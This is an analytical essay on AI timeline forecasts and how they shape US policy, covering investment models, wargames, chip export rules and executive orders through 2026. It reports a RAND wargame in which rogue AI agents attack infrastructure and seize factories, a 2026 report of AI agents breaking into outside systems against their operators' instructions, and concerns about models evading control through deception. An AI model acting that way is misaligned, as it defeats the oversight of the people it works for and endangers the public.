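The investor's $1,000 billion was an assumption, whereas the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), built by the research organisation Epoch AI, derives the returns from assumptions about automation. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the process into three parts. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to automate a larger share of work tasks. AI workers, people and capital then produce the world's output, some of which pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

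Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the best investment for 2025 came to $25 trillion. By comparison, OpenAI committed $500 billion to its Stargate data-centre project. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Much of that income would go to AI under full automation, so reaching it sooner is worth a very large investment.

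Potlogea and Ho then tried to lower this result with two changes. First, they reduced the perceived effect of research spending tenfold, because investors may ignore research benefits that go to other people. This barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the changes cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, still far more than investors were spending.

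That test is less demanding than it may appear, because even the doubtful planner gives full automation a 50% chance. We can learn little from the result about an investor who gives it 5%. In the technical paper's version of uncertainty, full automation is always possible, and the planner just doesn't know it yet. Unlike the planner, a company can go bankrupt, and it may have to share the gains with rivals and customers.

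Potlogea and Ho consider some of the model's results extremely unlikely, such as world growth of 23% in 2027, and they can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They still take the model as some evidence that the world was investing too little, leaving aside any harms from AI. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), advises readers to treat the results as qualitative, not as precise predictions. That advice seems right. GATE shows that a firm belief in full automation would justify spending on a scale nobody has attempted, but actual budgets could be lower because investors doubt that full automation will happen or because of practical obstacles that the model leaves out.

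### Should planners try to narrow the range of dates?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks that lasting disagreement among informed people should lead everyone to treat a wide range of dates as plausible. His 80% range for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are happening, when only crude responses will be possible. If he is right, the government in my example would learn little from its two-year wait, and the case for starting now would be stronger.

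Ord recommends that governments prepare more for the early arrival of transformative AI, when the world will be least ready, but that slow projects continue. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord gives transformative AI roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Some policies may help on one timeline and hurt on another. Limits on chip exports could slow China if transformative AI arrives soon, but by 2035 they might have given China 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry.

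The best decision depends on how much good a person could do in each scenario, as well as on how likely each scenario is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, guesses that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research became fully automated around 2035 than if it did so by 2027. Someone able to cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, and funders on somewhat longer ones.

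Elmore thinks people have spent far too much effort forecasting dates, and that a plan which changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. In the comments on her essay, David Manheim agreed about policy, arguing that a government facing 90% unemployment needs the same measures whether it has five years or seven. Another commenter, tlevin, also thought people planned too much around a median year, but named decisions for which a narrower range of dates would be very useful. Philanthropists need to know when to spend their money. Campaigners need to know whether the current US administration will make the crucial choices, and safety researchers need to know whether the most important models will resemble today's.

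In the benefits example (first row of the table), a perfect forecast today would let the government build the system only if it was going to need it, raising the expected gain from $15 billion to $22.5 billion. The forecast is therefore worth up to $7.5 billion to the government, three quarters of the cost of the system. The same forecast would be worth nothing for a policy whose benefits exceed its cost in every scenario, because the government would adopt that policy anyway.

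Real forecasts are much less informative, and p is often not the main unknown. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They would like forecasters to estimate what would happen with and without the policy, which would supply the other half of the formula.

### Can a small chance of disaster justify any expense?

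If L is large enough, C/L is close to zero, and even a small chance of catastrophe seems to justify spending almost anything. Sarma and colleagues raise this as an objection to planning for short timelines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates the reasoning with a model in which society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, and in some cases nearly all of it, to escape a roughly 1% risk of human extinction.

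That calculation compares a risky world with one in which the risk has gone. It gives the most that safety could be worth, but nobody is offering complete safety at any price. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, adds the missing term, the effectiveness of the spending. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, then at the best level of spending:

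*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He assumes the risk is 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what the average person consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 together gives 1.8%, so Jones's cautious first estimate is that society should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

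In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This assumes that half the risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With an initial risk of 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3%. Putting Jones's other values into the same equation gives a best amount of zero when the risk is below about 0.25%. So even the risk of human extinction doesn't justify every expense. But the answer depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. In Jones's simulations, a year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk.

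Jones also keeps the loss finite by counting only people alive today. The objection is stronger against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives, partly because precautions have risks of their own. Sarma and colleagues give the example of rules that entrench large companies or block defensive uses of AI. A precaution that lowers the chance of one catastrophe by one in a million may easily raise the chance of another by as much without anyone being able to tell.

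The risks experts report for AI are not that small. Even with slow progress, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe at 2%. An official who accepts that figure and still rejects an expensive precaution needs to argue that the precaution wouldn't work or would itself do too much harm.

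## How do forecasts reach officials, and what changes their minds?

Few officials read forecasting surveys. They hear about the future of AI from advisers, think tanks, hearings, company heads and, occasionally, a gripping story. Outsiders can often document that a forecast reached someone in power, but showing that it changed that person's mind is much harder.

### Advisers, forums and hearings

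A government can hire people who already have views about AI's future, as the US AI Safety Institute did when it made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Congress gets some of its advisers through fellowships. Kiri Wagstaff spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she applied machine learning to space exploration. She then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a science-policy fellowship, according to slides from her talk (Wagstaff, 2026). An adviser with this background can tell a senator whether a claim about an existing system is plausible. But that experience gives no special insight into when AGI will arrive, so the adviser probably has to pass on other people's forecasts on that question.

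Think tanks try to reach politicians directly. On 18 September 2025, about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. Participants offered widely varying timelines and competing definitions of AGI, including a system able to "automate the process of automation", but they broadly agreed that uncertainty was a reason to plan early. The federation drew up options such as a government hub for AI risk, modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center. The two representatives therefore heard a good case for preparing on any timeline, but little to help them choose between timelines. Outsiders can't tell whether either of them changed his mind, because the forum followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids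 attributing remarks to individuals.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group concerned with catastrophic risks, co-organised and funded the forum. It also published the best-known open letter on AI, which in March 2023 asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did so. An open letter can show officials that many prominent people are worried, but the signatories may be worried about different things.

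Testimony puts a forecast on the public record, often to support a particular request. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, summarises an argument that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made at a congressional hearing on AI and energy in April 2025. By its account, Schmidt dismissed the climate costs of AI because people are not set up to cooperate on climate change anyway, and said the country should build data centres faster because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. A legislator who accepts this argument when deciding a question about electricity also accepts a forecast about AGI.

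### *AI 2027* and the vice president

The scenario *AI 2027* is an unusually well-documented case of a forecast reaching the top of a government. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025 as a detailed story about an American AI company racing a Chinese rival. It ends with superintelligent AI causing either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance.

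The evidence about Vance comes from a podcast by the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. He released an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), on 15 May, and one with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), six days later. When they discussed AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He did not name the paper, but he very probably meant Kokotajlo's forecast.

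Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who wanted the scenario to make officials more cautious disagree about Vance's answer. The critic SE Gyges, in an exchange with readers included in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, considers it a complete failure. In his view, the thriller plot about China overwhelms the message about safety. One reader objected that the American policy community had been thinking in terms of competition with China for more than a decade, and saw it as an immensely positive outcome that a vice president had not immediately dismissed a pause. Both infer too much, because nobody recorded what Vance thought about a pause before he read the scenario. His answer therefore can't show whether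 the scenario moved him toward a pause, away from one, or not at all.

Officials may also have missed the scenario's uncertainty. In a note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story shows roughly the single most likely course of events, and that the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. They originally put this in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword. Anyone who remembers only the title and the plot will remember an earlier date than any of those medians.

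### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND asks officials to role-play AI scenarios in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which take two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total.

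One of the scenarios is about AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it that began in the spring of 2025. Participants first learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents, which have spread around the world and started to take over factories.

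Participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both. Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

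In another scenario, the United States learns that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company asks for government support because it believes it has reached AGI first. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of this scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

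These results show how a belief can affect advice, but not how people come to hold it. The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the organisers specify both the technology and the crisis. A participant can therefore give sensible advice about rogue AI agents while privately thinking they are decades away. RAND's notetakers recorded the questions participants asked and the capabilities and plans they wanted. To find out whether the exercise had persuaded anyone, they would have needed to ask participants, before and after it, how likely they thought such a crisis was.

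The participants' backgrounds also matter. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The series has since added ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

Other groups run similar games, and some have involved officials who work closely with a head of government. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years, including how destabilising a race between AI developers can be. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International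 Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, partly because advanced AI might arrive soon.

Smith and colleagues think rehearsal is worthwhile because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises. In their view, AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance.

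### Company heads and a live demonstration

The heads of AI companies can take their forecasts to officials in person and back them with lobbying and money. Dario Amodei's experience suggests that this may not be enough to persuade them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that Anthropic strongly suspected AI would transform every area of policy within a few years, but that officials who looked at what AI could do at the time saw something closer to the latest consumer app. Most could not be convinced that anything but a hands-off approach made sense.

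Anthropic therefore asked for less. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures, and argued for export controls and better data on employment. Amodei admits that good laws would have been hard to write even if there had been the political will, since nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take.

Amodei thinks the evidence became "undeniable" in the first half of 2026. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities posed a real threat to banks and critical infrastructure. He reports that many policymakers have since become more open to acting. He now wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

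It is plausible that a working model persuaded officials when years of argument had not, because officials can understand that a model can break into a bank without having an opinion about scaling laws. But Amodei is describing the effect of his own company's product in an essay that asks for legislation. He also writes that, in the same period, other AI companies had come to accept positions Anthropic had held for years. Officials may have changed their minds partly because the industry was resisting less.

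A demonstration also convinces people only of the capability it shows. Amodei treats Mythos Preview as a sign that biological dangers may soon follow, and that AI systems may escape human control not long after. An official could accept all the claims about its hacking and still reject both predictions.

Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a meeting where former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed on how much was at stake but disagreed about what to do. One thought the evidence of continued progress justified export controls. Another wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology might develop in several ways.

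### What experiments have found

The clearest evidence about AI and legislators comes from a field experiment in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics. One story, which Schiff and Schiff describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

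Schiff and Schiff measured how many offices clicked on a link to learn more, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories increased it by 34%. They concluded that stories were as effective as expertise, and found no difference between ethical and economic arguments. These percentages are relative, so if three in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about four would have responded to a story.

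A legislator who clicks on a link in an email may be interested without agreeing with the message. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can make state legislators less supportive of the childcare policy being promoted. A story about AI might likewise attract an official's attention while making the proposed law less popular. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard far less about AI. Schiff's more recent *How New Issues Become Polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in three states. A survey can show what legislators think but can't isolate what persuaded them.

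Other experiments have measured beliefs directly, though not beliefs about AI. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) recruited 400 people, mostly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much cash transfers or school meals would increase school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects, then saw new results and estimated again.

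Vivalt and Coville describe how far each person moved with a simple equation:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If *k* is 0.5, the official moves halfway towards the study's finding, to a new estimate of 3. Someone who reasons correctly from the evidence should have a higher *k* when the study is more precise. Whether the news is good or bad shouldn't affect *k*.

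The researchers randomly showed people an outlying result either 2 points above or 2 points below their own expectation, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none. People changed their beliefs more after better-than-expected results than after worse ones, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone who started with the same beliefs and updated them correctly would. They also became overconfident, and the range in which they were 95% confident was 31% narrower than it should have been.

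Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but they were no more biased in how they updated their beliefs.

It is unclear how the good-news bias would apply to AI, since an official could see faster progress as good or bad news. The neglect of precision seems more likely to carry over, so a forecast of AGI in 2030 with a range of 40 years might move an official nearly as much as the same forecast with a range of four. Vivalt and Coville's respondents paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size instead of a confidence interval, so there may be a partial remedy. But forecasts of AGI have no sample size in this sense, and forecasters would need another way to make their uncertainty vivid.

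Who gives the advice also influences officials. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between hypothetical programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, a difference larger than the effect of most programmes. If officials treat AI forecasts similarly, a trusted adviser's opinion could influence them more than a very large survey.

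Information can also spread from one politician to another. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He briefed each legislator on four of 16 real bills, chosen at random, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had and had not been briefed on a bill. Colleagues then took cues from the briefed legislators. Someone who wants to change a legislature's view of AI may only need to persuade the few members whom others consult.

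We can learn little about presidents and prime ministers from these experiments. A researcher can email 7,300 legislative offices at random, but a country has only one head of government, who also has intelligence briefings, party interests and foreign rivals to consider. Vivalt and Coville point out, however, that senior officials often have no time to read research, and may rely on briefings from people like those in their sample. If those people are overconfident, senior officials could become overconfident too, although a good adviser might correct the error first.

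### Do companies supply the forecasts that suit them?

The AI Now Institute thinks that officials have absorbed a view of the future that mainly benefits the companies promoting it. In its view, the belief that AGI is always about to arrive gives investors a reason to keep paying for data centres. It also gives governments a reason to help their own companies win and an excuse to ignore the harm that existing systems do. The institute thinks warnings about extinction make this worse, because they portray AI as enormously powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

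The institute supports this with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. An article in *Tech Policy Press* that month asked why policymakers were nevertheless acting as if AGI were imminent. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Reagan administration spent $1 billion on it in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, and it failed even by its own standards.

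The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it predates the advances of 2026 and covered only one route to AGI. A researcher who thinks scaling alone will fail may still expect someone to find the missing ideas soon.

The usual reply to the institute is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to gain from them. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. Holly Elmore campaigns for an indefinite pause, which would badly hurt AI companies. Amodei's proposal would let the government block his own products, although Anthropic might cope with strict testing better than a smaller competitor. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have no obvious stake in AI sales, and they too think AGI will probably arrive this century. But they expect it so much later than company leaders do that their forecasts lend little support to the companies' timelines.

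Gyges has a better version of the objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In his view, Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI shows that he disagreed with the company about something serious, but he may have kept many of its assumptions, such as its belief in the overriding importance of computing power. Independent forecasters also depend on data from inside the companies, as the AI Futures Project did in its latest update, so even a sincere forecaster can repeat an error that began in a company.

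Philanthropists can also influence which future scenarios officials rehearse, by paying for some exercises and not others. Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn were among the donors to the RAND centre that runs the "Day After AGI" exercises. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no particular reason to doubt this.

People with no stake in AI often lack access to the most advanced models, so officials can't remove these biases by listening only to them. Officials can also try to check more of the claims themselves. Participants at the Capitol forum wanted the government to be able to test AI systems independently. RAND's players reached a similar view when the fictional company told them it had built AGI, because they had to decide whether to believe the company before they could decide whether to help it.

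## Have beliefs about advanced AI changed United States policy?

Beliefs about advanced AI have probably changed which chips the American government restricts and what it asks AI companies to report. They are a weaker explanation for why it later loosened or repealed many of those rules, since trade, party politics and business interests also explain this well.

### Selling chips to China

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips. It would usually refuse these licences. ChatGPT came out seven weeks later, so officials were not reacting to its success.

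They were working from the older idea that progress in AI depends on large amounts of computing power and that a few countries control the supply. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made this argument in *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report for a Georgetown University research centre, and Khan later joined the staff of the National Security Council. In March 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, went further in a speech three weeks before the new rule, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

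The technical details of the rule also suggest that it was aimed at AI. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Fast data exchange matters most when thousands of chips work together on one task, such as training a large model. Most weapons use older and simpler chips, which China could still buy.

But military motives also explain much of the 2022 rule restricting chip exports to China. The Commerce Department justified it by China's use of supercomputers and AI for weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses, and its announcement did not mention AGI. In 2015 the government had already stopped Intel from supplying processors to Chinese supercomputing centres because of their suspected links to nuclear weapons work. There was an industrial motive as well, since Congress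 had just approved about $52 billion to expand chip manufacturing at home. An official could have supported the rule for any of these reasons without expecting AGI soon.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025, after leaving office, that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, and that American leadership mattered because such systems would have profound economic, military and intelligence uses. This shows that by then at least one senior Biden official expected such AI within a few years. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in 2022, because expectations had risen in the meantime. The belief that computing power drives AI progress probably determined which chips the 2022 rule covered, but there is little sign that predictions of when AGI would arrive affected that choice.

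The government then changed the controls repeatedly:

| Date | Decision | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Extend the controls to chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market | Closing a loophole and limiting military uses of AI |
| December 2024 | Restrict high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools | Slowing China's production of advanced chips for weapons and AI |
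| January 2025 | Limit AI chip sales to most countries, and control the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models | Keeping the most advanced AI in trusted hands |
| April 2025 | Require licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | The risk that China would use it in supercomputers |
| May 2025 | Withdraw the January 2025 rule | The burden on companies and the offence to other countries |
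| July 2025 | Promise licences for the H20 | Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| December 2025 | Allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds | Jobs, manufacturing and revenue |
| January 2026 | Review H200 licences case by case, with a limit on volume | Allowing sales without reducing the American supply |

Expectations about future AI are clearest in a rule that the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. The rule restricted the export of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A government has little reason to do this unless it expects such models to be dangerous in the wrong hands.

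The loosening of chip export controls is harder to interpret. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That argument makes much more sense if the two countries will be competing for customers for many years than if superintelligence is two years away and whoever has the most chips will build it first. So a belief in slower progress could have justified the change.

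The terms of the sales suggest other motives, however. Lutnick also connected the H20 decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales, and Trump described haggling over the percentage. These payments do not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands. The H200 was also about six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for access to China. Trade and revenue are enough to explain these decisions, and any change in officials' expectations of AI may have been only a convenient justification.

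### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This requirement was aimed at models that did not yet exist, since GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was trained with about a fifth of that many calculations, according to outside estimates.

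The order also listed three dangers. A model might help people without expertise make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. No model in 2023 was known to evade human control this way to any serious degree, so the text of the order itself included a forecast.

Beliefs about advanced AI are the best explanation for the reporting rule, but a much weaker one for the rest of the order. Most of it dealt with more familiar matters, such as discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and hiring foreign experts. The White House had published a "blueprint" for an AI bill of rights a year earlier, and would probably have acted on many of these problems without any concern about future models. The reporting rule was fairly easy to adopt because leading companies had already promised, in July 2023, to test their models before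 release.

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, which accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. The repeal did not require a new forecast of how AI would develop. In June 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* still described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

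Some of the work survived the repeal. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had created, dropping "safety" from the title, but kept its role in testing advanced models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluating such models for national security risks. Officials who disliked the language of AI safety apparently still thought it useful to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

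### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, between Trump's election and inauguration, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission, which advises Congress but cannot make policy, listed this first among its recommendations. It wanted the government to offer AI and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and to give their supplies the highest priority rating used in defence purchasing.

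The commissioners believed that AGI was achievable, that the first country to build it would gain a large advantage, and that China was trying to build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that their report contained little evidence for the claim about China. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who argued for the idea most publicly, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the military. He may well have been sincere, but Palantir stood to gain from more defence spending on AI.

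Trump's Genesis Mission, launched a year later, resembles the proposal at first sight. According to ExecutiveGov, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to great national efforts "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission". The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*, begins by describing a race for global dominance in AI.

In announcing the Genesis Mission, the administration adopted the comparison with the Manhattan Project but not the goal of building AGI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for scientific research. Someone could support this while expecting AI to remain a useful laboratory tool for decades.

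### David Sacks and the takeoff that had not come

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, made the administration's most explicit argument about timelines. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that instead the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and people still had to direct the models and check their work. He added that the situation could change.

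His observations were reasonable, but they did not refute the forecasts he was attacking. *AI 2027*, for example, placed takeoff in 2027, so its absence in August 2025 was roughly consistent with that forecast. Similar scores among the leading companies are also weak evidence of how fast all of them are improving, though they are better evidence against the fear that one company would soon have a monopoly.

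Sacks's view is a poor explanation for the administration's policies, although it fitted them very well. If no company is about to build a superintelligence, the government can leave safety largely to the companies and concentrate on selling American technology abroad. But Trump had repealed Biden's order seven months before Sacks's post, the AI Action Plan had come out in July, and the administration had already promised the H20 licences. Sacks may have held the view privately for some time, but his post shows only that he found support in GPT-5 for decisions the government had already made.

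In June 2026, after the demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities earlier that year, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI introduces new national security considerations and calls for coordinated action by government agencies. The timing, and the emphasis on cybersecurity in the accompanying fact sheet, suggest that the new capabilities helped persuade the administration to do more about a specific security problem, although it remained generally opposed to regulation.

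### September 2026: the labs ask for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development and allow more time to manage its risks. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who head competing companies, immediately endorsed it, according to The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is ‘high IQ president’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic safety researcher, had just warned that AI could lead to human extinction fairly soon, and AI agents had reportedly broken into outside systems against their operators' instructions.

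Trump answered two days later on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. He called the fear of an existential crisis a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, 2026) and argued that restrictions on American companies would benefit Chinese ones.

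Some of this was about domestic politics. Protests against data centres had spread across the country before the midterm elections, and two prominent Trump supporters, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Mike Rogers in Michigan, had backed moratoriums on building them in their states. Trump has also long quarrelled with Amodei, whom he accused of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and he might have reacted differently to the same plan from someone he liked.

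Trump repeated the message for the rest of the month. On 21 September he insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead in "super intelligence" and rejected "globalist" control of it, according to Ward Clark's *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more measured at the Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios argued against new international governance structures that might constrain innovation, but described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses.

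### What the "super intelligence" order does

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and other official documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Kratsios had until 28 November to propose a legal definition to put before Congress.

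For now, "super intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI. The law firm Wiley quotes that definition in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, which would include a spam filter. In *AI by any other name?* (2026), the lawyer Jennifer Dickey likewise calls the immediate change linguistic.

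Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence" is very weak evidence that anyone in the White House expects superintelligence in the usual sense. Trump had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, as quoted by Political Wire in *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

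Trump adopted the new name as praise, and by mid-October he was calling people who refused to use it "THE ENEMY!" The word is an odd choice for marketing, given how others have used it. Jason Blazakis points out in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion piece for Talking Points Memo, that optimists associate superintelligence with abundance, while writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the word for something they expect to kill everyone.

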